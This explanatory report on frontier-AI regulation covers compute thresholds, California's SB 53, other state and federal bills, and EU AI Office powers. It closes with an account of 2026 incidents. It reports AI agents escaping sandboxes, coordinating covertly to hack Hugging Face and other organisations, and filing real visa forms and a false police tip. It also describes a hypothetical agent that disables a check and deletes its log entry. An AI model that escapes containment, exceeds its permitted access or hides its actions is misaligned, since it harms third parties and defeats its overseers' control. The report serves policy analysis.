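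All of these are far from the frontier. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. That is at least 230 times the estimate for the 72-billion-parameter internet run. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At full speed, it could do all the arithmetic of that internet run in about five minutes.

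Even if training runs over the internet stopped growing, efficiency gains would bring more capabilities within their reach. A capability that first required 10^26 operations would be achievable with a 4.3 × 10^23-operation run after about five years if efficiency tripled each year, three years if it grew sixfold, or two years if it grew sixteenfold. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of clusters that governments do not monitor. That would work best against methods like DiLoCo, in which every group has to hold the whole model, and less well against Agora's method, which splits the model among the contributors.

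### What the largest runs still show

A good defence of compute thresholds is that the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If methods also improve threefold each year, a leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold in a year, while that of a follower with a fixed budget grows only threefold. The follower can then reach old capabilities with less compute, but the leader should still reach new ones first. The *"Secret Sauce"* paper supports this, attributing most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied, compared with 7.5-fold for algorithmic improvements that all developers shared. It finds that better methods mattered most below the frontier.

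*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that if better methods mainly help large runs, even AI systems that do their own research would eventually need more compute to keep improving. Frontier development would then remain tied to large data centres, which are hard to hide.

This defence works better for companies than for individual models. OpenAI was still a leader when it trained GPT-5, even if the model's final training run was smaller than the previous model's. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most of the best models of its time without clearly outperforming them. A government looking for new dangers would do better to find out which companies are at the frontier and then ask about everything they are building.

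A law could do this by applying to any developer whose revenue, or spending on AI research, exceeds a set amount. Spending seems the better test, because OpenAI's research spending rose while its final training run shrank. A revenue test would also miss a well-funded company that has not yet sold anything, including one that keeps its best model for itself. A duty on the company would cover the invented agent that deleted its log entry, even if that agent were a small model distilled from a larger one. But companies could move research into subsidiaries, and officials would need rules about which costs count.

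Capability triggers address the danger more directly by attaching duties to any model that can, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack. But they depend on tests, which come late and which a developer may prefer not to run. Heim and Koessler suggested using capability triggers alongside compute. They also proposed counting users to catch models that many people rely on, though nobody knows that number before release. A sensible law might cover any company that passes either a spending or a compute threshold, then use capability tests to decide what further duties the company has. It would still miss a training run by hundreds of volunteers with no company behind them, but such runs are currently too small to reach the frontier.

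## California's disclosure law and the state laws that followed

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, combines a compute threshold with a test of company size. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the federal reporting order. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for emergencies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), though SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do.

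### Who the law covers and what they must disclose

The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to post-training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to be that large. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

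A company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train isn't a frontier developer, however rich it is. Developers must report incidents only if they involve models above the compute threshold, so a developer might not have to report an incident involving a small model it distilled from a large one.

California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027, but only the Legislature can change them. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust them by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Regulation would have been quicker than legislation, which matters if the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year.

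Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that makes detailed promises can break the law more easily than one that makes vague ones. A company can drop a promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

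When a developer releases a new frontier model, or substantially changes an old one, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers must report basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would harm security, but must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. The leading companies already published much of this voluntarily, but SB 53 made it compulsory. The law also banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

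The most useful new information probably concerns internal deployment. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it gives OES in writing. As in Biden's order, the word "any" means that a company that has assessed nothing may have nothing to report. The gap is smaller here, because the company must explain in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its oversight, and must then follow that framework.

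### What counts as a critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

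The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

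These definitions leave out a lot. If foreign spies stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, and by then nobody could be sure where all the copies were. A gang that closely directed a model's attack on a power grid might also fall outside the law, since the cyberattack clause covers only models acting without meaningful human oversight. A chief executive who used loyal agents to take power might fall outside it too. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes any risk from the federal government's lawful activity.

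According to the Assembly committee, legislators amended the bill to satisfy its opponents, including by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. That change especially weakened the law as an early-warning system, because the government could still use a warning about a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

CalMatters describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened, but the fourth category requires no harm. It is also the only category that could cover the hypothetical agent that deleted its log entry. Nobody was testing that agent for such behaviour, so the dispute would be over whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers could argue that one disabled permissions check hardly changes the odds of 50 deaths. The engineer could reply that the agent was working on its successor's training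 code and had concealed what it did. The company first decides whether to report, and if it doesn't, the state may never learn of the incident.

The definition was too narrow to cover some of the incidents of 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents that summer, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called this a mistake.

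### Deadlines and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. If the engineer found the missing log entry on July 16 and the lawyers agreed that it counted as a critical safety incident, OES would hear by July 31, whereas under the 2024 federal proposal officials might have waited until mid-November. But the deadline runs only from discovery, and although the framework has to describe how the company identifies incidents, the company decides how thoroughly to look for them.

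The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tenth of the figure in an earlier draft, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but would not face this fine for failing to do so.

### The Office of Emergency Services

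Developers and members of the public send reports to OES, California's disaster agency, through an online portal under its Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The act gives it no express power to demand logs, question engineers or test the model, so officials would depend on the company's voluntary cooperation for anything beyond the report.

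The office now employs at least one expert on the subject, Michael Chen, who co-wrote a long study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. One expert may be enough while reports are rare, but not if the state widens the definition of an incident.

SB 53 exempts the reports from California's Public Records Act, and only staff with a specific need may see those on internal use. OES or the attorney general may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Neither has to share anything, so other officials might never see a warning. Publishing the reports would also be risky, since a description of how an agent escaped its controls might help someone reproduce the escape.

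The secrecy also makes the law's first year hard to judge. The first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' (OES) *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports. Until OES releases the summary, a lack of public reports about filings doesn't show that companies filed nothing. Enforcement should be easier to see, because the attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty.

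The summary may not reveal much either. It will contain only anonymised totals for the incidents OES has reviewed, and because the law covers so few companies, even a breakdown by type of incident could reveal who filed. A total of zero would also be hard to interpret, since it might mean that nothing serious had happened, that the definition was too narrow, or that companies had not reported incidents.

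### Trust, and how much verification

*Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, defends SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late to prevent serious harm. SB 53 lets AI companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices, and requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. Government bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims.

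That last step is the weakest. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the act supports this criticism. A company could publish an excellent framework, ignore it and send OES reassuring summaries every quarter, and OES would have no routine way to find out. Legislators had considered requiring independent audits from 2030, but dropped the requirement along with the other amendments.

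Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and they raise several practical problems for the officials who implement the law. One is how detailed a company's framework has to be. A company can't violate a commitment that its framework leaves out, and officials can't easily tell whether it has kept a promise to take "appropriate" precautions.

Another question is how to triage incident reports. Under the current definition, OES should receive few reports, most of them alarming. A broader definition would bring in more early warnings but also many minor failures, and someone would have to pick out the urgent reports. Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that it is told about serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement. Two contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, although the study recommends more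 scrutiny of those companies.

California has started to add the independent auditing that was missing. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saying that industry should not "simply grade its own homework". *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also called for changes to SB 53 in August, asking the state to "expand safeguards".

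Newsom also ordered OES and another agency to propose further changes, including a duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He published the recommendations on November 18. They go far beyond disclosure, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during both training and deployment. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of recursive self-improvement. With these changes, the invented agent's behaviour would probably be reportable, and officials could act on it. The changes are still only recommendations, and many resemble the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

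### New York, Illinois and Utah

SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses much the same compute and revenue tests as California. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the law had applied to the invented case, New York would have received the report by July 19, twelve days before California. Those days would be valuable while the agent still had its access, but a shorter deadline doesn't help if the company's lawyers decide that an incident is not reportable. The choice of recipient may matter more in the long run, since a department that supervises banks is used to examining reluctant companies,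 though it will still have to find people who understand AI.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's law on verification by adding audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company compares its logs as it promised in its framework, and might find a problem that the company had missed and so could not have reported, whatever the deadline.

Utah's HB 286, a similar bill, had the same 10^26 threshold and would have given developers 15 days to report safety incidents to the state's AI office. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Utah Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the next session.

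### Federal bills that would replace state duties

The letter to Utah was part of a wider effort to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws more reliably by passing a statute.

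The most detailed attempt is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It borrows heavily from the state laws, including the $500 million revenue test. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it also has California's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, with reports going to both federal and state regulators.

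The draft would add the verification that SB 53 lacks. Licensed independent auditors would check every six months whether large developers were following their safety plans, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would oversee the system with $300 million over three years.

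In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how developers build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The draft would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which critics told Tech Times was hard to distinguish from abolishing them. Audits every six months would be a much better way than SB 53 to find out what developers are doing, but a freeze would stop California from correcting problems such as its narrow definition of an incident. Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, told a panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

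Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft because a single bill might have had to go through eight House committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23. It would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish risk plans, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification.

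Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53 does. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would instead make the federal law a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects of a floor, but a bill would still need Trump's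 signature or enough votes to override his veto.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate proposal that senators have been working on. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models, which would give officials a direct power to act on a warning.

SB 53 already lets OES designate federal incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and a developer that follows them no longer has to report to the state. This would save companies from filing the same report twice, but it would leave federal officials as the only recipients. If they were slow, or reluctant to embarrass a company the president favoured, state officials would not have a copy of the report. OES would have to withdraw the designation if the federal rules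 became weaker, but it could have trouble noticing if federal officials stopped reading the reports while the rules stayed the same.

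## The EU's documentation, incident and inspection rules

Since August 2, 2026, the European AI Office has had the power to test a company's models and demand its records, which California's Office of Emergency Services has no express power to do. The European office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Companies' duties under the rules began in August 2025, a year before the office could enforce them, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

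### What a developer must disclose, and when

Developers' first duty under the Act is to notify the European Commission of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes that threshold, or once they know it will, according to the Commission's online copy of *Article 52*. A company that decided in late April to start a 10^26-operation run in May would have to notify the Commission by mid-May, whereas the 2024 US proposal would have let it wait until July 15.

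The developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, the number of users and the tools the model can access. This power partly makes up for the weakening link between compute and capability, but officials have to find out about the smaller model some other way.

The second duty, in Article 53, is to keep technical documentation of the model's design, training data, compute and energy use, and evaluation results. The developer has to hand it over only if the AI Office asks.

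Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These requirements are broad, so most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can follow the Code or show that they comply with Article 55 in some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

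Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing risk and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It also sends the office a report on each systemic-risk model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report gives the model's test results and the signatory's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. In California, officials mostly see what the company publishes, plus a summary of its assessments of internal use.

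Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The list covers misuse and misalignment fairly well. It doesn't include a company's leaders using their own models to take power, although signatories must also look for risks that aren't on the list.

The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm, and run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

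| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

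The five-day category covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt, which California's law doesn't. It's less clear whether the category covers the invented agent that deleted its log entry. If the company's lawyers accepted that using an engineer's password to disable a check was a serious cybersecurity breach, the company would have to tell the office by July 21, ten days before it had to tell California. But they could argue that the breach was minor because nothing left the company's network. A near miss doesn't trigger any of these deadlines, though the Code treats one as a possible reason to update the model's report.

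### Powers to ask, test and restrict

Unlike the agencies that received the American reports, the AI Office can act directly on what it learns. It normally starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its Scientific Panel of outside experts.

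The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how much access officials can demand. They can use the model through its programming interface, as a customer would, or obtain its source code, its weights, and access to the machines that host it. They can inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. An official would need roughly this much access to rerun the invented agent's night and work out whether it habitually conceals things.

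If an evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence that the company broke the law. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

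These powers are strongest over models that a company wants to sell in Europe. Barring a model from the European market would not stop an American company from using it internally. To restrict internal use, officials would have to rely on fines or the threat of action against the company's other products.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training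 data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The second set was mainly about copyright, so the figure of more than 30 companies overstates how much of this first effort concerned catastrophic risk.

In September, a Commission spokesperson told developers it was high time they got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily given the office documents about incidents that summer in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

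On November 6 the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. In an interview covered by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission was asking because it couldn't form an overall picture from the companies' reports and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the incidents they had reported included OpenAI's summer break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

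The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, about four months after both companies had disclosed their agents' break-ins. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

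The office moved from general questions to specific ones within about ten weeks, and it apparently noticed that the first documents were inadequate. That is better than a system in which nobody reads the reports, but it is far too slow for dealing with an agent that is still running.

The companies may also have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption covers the escaped test agents. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 lends this argument some support, because it explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though the companies could answer that they had meant to keep these tests away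 from the real world.

If the exemption is broad, the AI Office could lose its claim to information about internal models when that information would be most useful, and the law would not cover the hypothetical agent until its developer decided to sell it.

### Staff, documents, access and cost

Even before the office's powers began, critics doubted that it had enough technical staff. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 employees, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She added that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides support. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and its Scientific Panel has 60 members.

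This reply is only partly convincing. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9, and its members should be able to tell officials whether a test result is alarming. But most are academics with other jobs, so they can't replace full-time staff who reconstruct what an agent did over several days. And 40 people could quickly run out of time if two or three companies had serious incidents at once.

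A second objection is that the office depends on documents the companies write themselves. Virkkunen's account of the summer supports this. More worryingly, she also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, in which case even an honest company can't give a complete answer. The Code's requirement for outside evaluators helps a little, since they may find behaviour the company missed. The Commission also told reporters in September that it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models in itself. That would help it check the companies' claims about a model's abilities, but it wouldn't reveal an incident on a company's own servers that nobody had noticed.

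Europe also depends on companies elsewhere for access to their models. In spring 2026 the Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but did not get access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI did offer the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model, without being pressed. If the Commission has to wait for such offers, it will see only the models that companies are willing to show it.

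The Commission replied that the problem would end in August, when its enforcement powers began. Its spokesperson said it would then "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In June, before the powers began, Anthropic agreed to give access. The prospect of compulsion may have helped, although the months of talks may have been enough on their own. The new powers make refusal much more expensive, but a company could still respond by keeping its best model out of Europe, which would leave officials with little information about it and possibly no legal right to more.

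Compliance costs matter more for small developers than for the leading companies. A training run on a thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, reaches the European threshold in about 116 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $5.6 million. A compliance team of five people at $200,000 each would add about 18% to that in the first year, but the same team would be a negligible expense for a company that spends billions on training. As methods improve and computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross a fixed threshold. The Commission says that signing the Code reduces paperwork and gives companies more legal certainty. The Commission can also accept a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk.

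Enforcement also carries political risk. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and two American companies would be the first subjects of a formal investigation. The Commission might therefore hesitate to use its strongest powers even when its technical staff recommend using them.

### Confidentiality and its limits

Companies are more likely to hand over sensitive information if they trust officials to protect it. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. They must keep that data secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Independent experts who evaluate a model must follow security protocols. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check whether they have had recent contracts with any AI developer.

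Despite this protection, the Commission and national authorities may exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission can share confidential material with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. This makes it easier for a warning to reach someone who can act on it, but it also gives hackers more places to steal the material from.

A company that faces a fine also has a right to see the evidence. Under the July 2026 regulation, its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full, unredacted file, which may include a competitor's secrets. They aren't allowed to pass these secrets on to the company. If one of them takes a job with that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission, but the regulation doesn't forbid the move.

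The same regulation lets the Commission make a developer switch off logging of how officials use its model, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This makes sense because a company that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them. But the logs would also be the company's best evidence if an official used the access for something else, such as helping a European competitor or looking for ways to hack a foreign government. Without them, the company would have to rely on the Commission's account of what happened during the test.

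## The 2026 agent incidents and how governments learned of them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and reported it to law enforcement before either company knew whose agents were responsible. Anthropic disclosed several incidents of its own over the next three months. Authorities learned of some of these incidents within days and of others only after months.

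### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards and estimated in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so this looks more like misalignment than an accident.

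OpenAI had several earlier warnings, which it described in a technical report on August 26. OpenAI says that agents in a training run had got around the block on internet access by May 26, and that an internal team saw some of this at about the same time. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, reported the flaw to the vendor on July 6, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders of incident response still did not understand that the agents were exchanging messages, or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings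 that the company missed or failed to act on.

The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible, but suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. An investigator reading this would have looked for a criminal and had no reason to suspect a safety test at an American AI company.

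OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses an earlier OpenAI presentation that dated this call to July 16. A separate alert on July 19 led OpenAI to find Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored outside the company. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials on July 20, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

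According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, European Commission officials said OpenAI had told them before that. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to realise that its agents were involved, then told the Commission within about a day. This quick disclosure is weak evidence that companies will volunteer bad news, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the connection would probably have come out anyway. The earlier warnings, which nobody outside the company could see, took much longer to emerge. OpenAI did not say in its first statement how long the agents had had access before anyone detected them, as The Record noted. The public heard about the May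 escape on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, 71 days after it happened.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check this, because OpenAI's report was outside the scope of its investigation.

### Anthropic's tests, visa applications and police tip

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests run by Irregular, an outside firm. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). The misconfigured tests dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The Commission learned of the breaches before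 the public did.

In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, two of which involved public authorities. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay.

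| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When authorities heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 11–13 | July 20 | Law enforcement by July 16, the Commission by July 21 | 9 days to detection, then about 1 day |
| Breaches in Irregular's tests | From April | By July 30 | The Commission by July 30 | Up to 4 months in total |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | By October | At least 4 months in total for the first |
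| False police tip | July | Late September | Early October | 7 to 13 weeks to detection, then under 3 weeks |

In the police case, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed anything, so a shorter reporting deadline would have saved little time. The State Department and the police had evidence in their own files, since they received the forms and the tip directly, but they apparently didn't know that an AI model had sent them.

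Other incidents may never have become public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not mean their models had stayed contained. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

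### Why California did not require a report

At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services (OES) said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach had not killed or injured anyone, so the only category in the law that might still have applied was the one for models that deceive their developers. That category excludes tests designed to provoke the deception, and KQED interpreted the exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

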